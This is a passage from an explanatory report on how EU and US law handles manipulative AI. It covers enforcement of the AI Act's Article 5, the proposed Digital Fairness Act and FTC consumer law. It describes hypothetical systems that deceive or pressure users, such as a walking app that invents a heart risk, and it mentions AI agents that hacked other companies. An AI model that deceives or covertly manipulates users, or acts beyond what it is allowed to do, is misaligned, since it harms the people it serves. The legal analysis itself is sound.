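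The ban probably needs a threshold as long as it carries such large fines, but the smoking example overstates the need for one. The chatbot could ask smokers for permission, as the language tutor does. Experiments suggest that telling people about a default often weakens its effect only a little, though the experiments didn't test subliminal techniques. Lawmakers could keep the threshold for the ban and separately require consent to covert techniques, with smaller fines for violations. Companies could then still offer these tools to anyone who agreed to them.

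### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

National authorities enforce Article 5 on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file. Complaints work better against open pressure than against hidden influence, because people can hardly report influence they don't notice.

Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices in September 2026, covering telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). That investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other companies, not manipulation, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. No fines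 under the manipulation ban appear to have been reported so far.

More enforcement may follow. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the AI Office is gaining 38 staff to monitor AI companies. The European Commission also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks the new rules address.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left its rules on manipulation unchanged. They delayed duties for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions, both concerning AI-generated sexual images, that have applied since 2 December. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they rolled back nothing already in force.

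### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The ban's harm threshold matters less when a company is selling something. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase, even if they cause no significant harm. A regulator could use it against the supplement chatbot before anyone fell into debt.

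On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. Article 10(1) of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this ban would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the existing ban on manipulative interfaces in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

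The proposal would probably also cover the walking app if a company runs it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a transactional decision. An invented heart risk that kept people using the app could therefore be illegal even if the extra walking did them good. It is less certain whether the proposal would cover the shaming energy assistant. The assistant deceives nobody, so the result would depend on whether open pressure counts as manipulation.

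The definition of vulnerability would also be broader than in Article 5(1)(b), since vulnerability could arise from any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Loneliness after a bereavement might qualify, but passing loneliness probably wouldn't.

The proposal would ban adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, which under EU law includes health data. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal omits a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which the European Commission's own impact assessment had favoured. A supplement company couldn't use medical records to target people, but might still find anxious people through their shopping habits. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, but objects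 that it leaves too much of the work to users.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders, so a public health agency that covertly steered people towards exercise in a free app would probably fall outside it. The AI Act's ban does cover public bodies, but only if significant harm is likely. The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply a year after they entered into force.

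### American consumer law

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI, but its consumer law covers many of the same systems, alongside the state laws on mental-health chatbots. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive and unfair commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, even unintentionally, about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The supplement chatbot could be deceptive if it made unsupported health claims, and so could the walking app if its false figure helped to sell subscriptions. Honest shaming about energy use would probably be neither deceptive nor unfair. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used consumer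 law against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC has little power over genuine charities, so a case like Tessa's would depend more on state law and on what the agency could prove against the company that ran the software.
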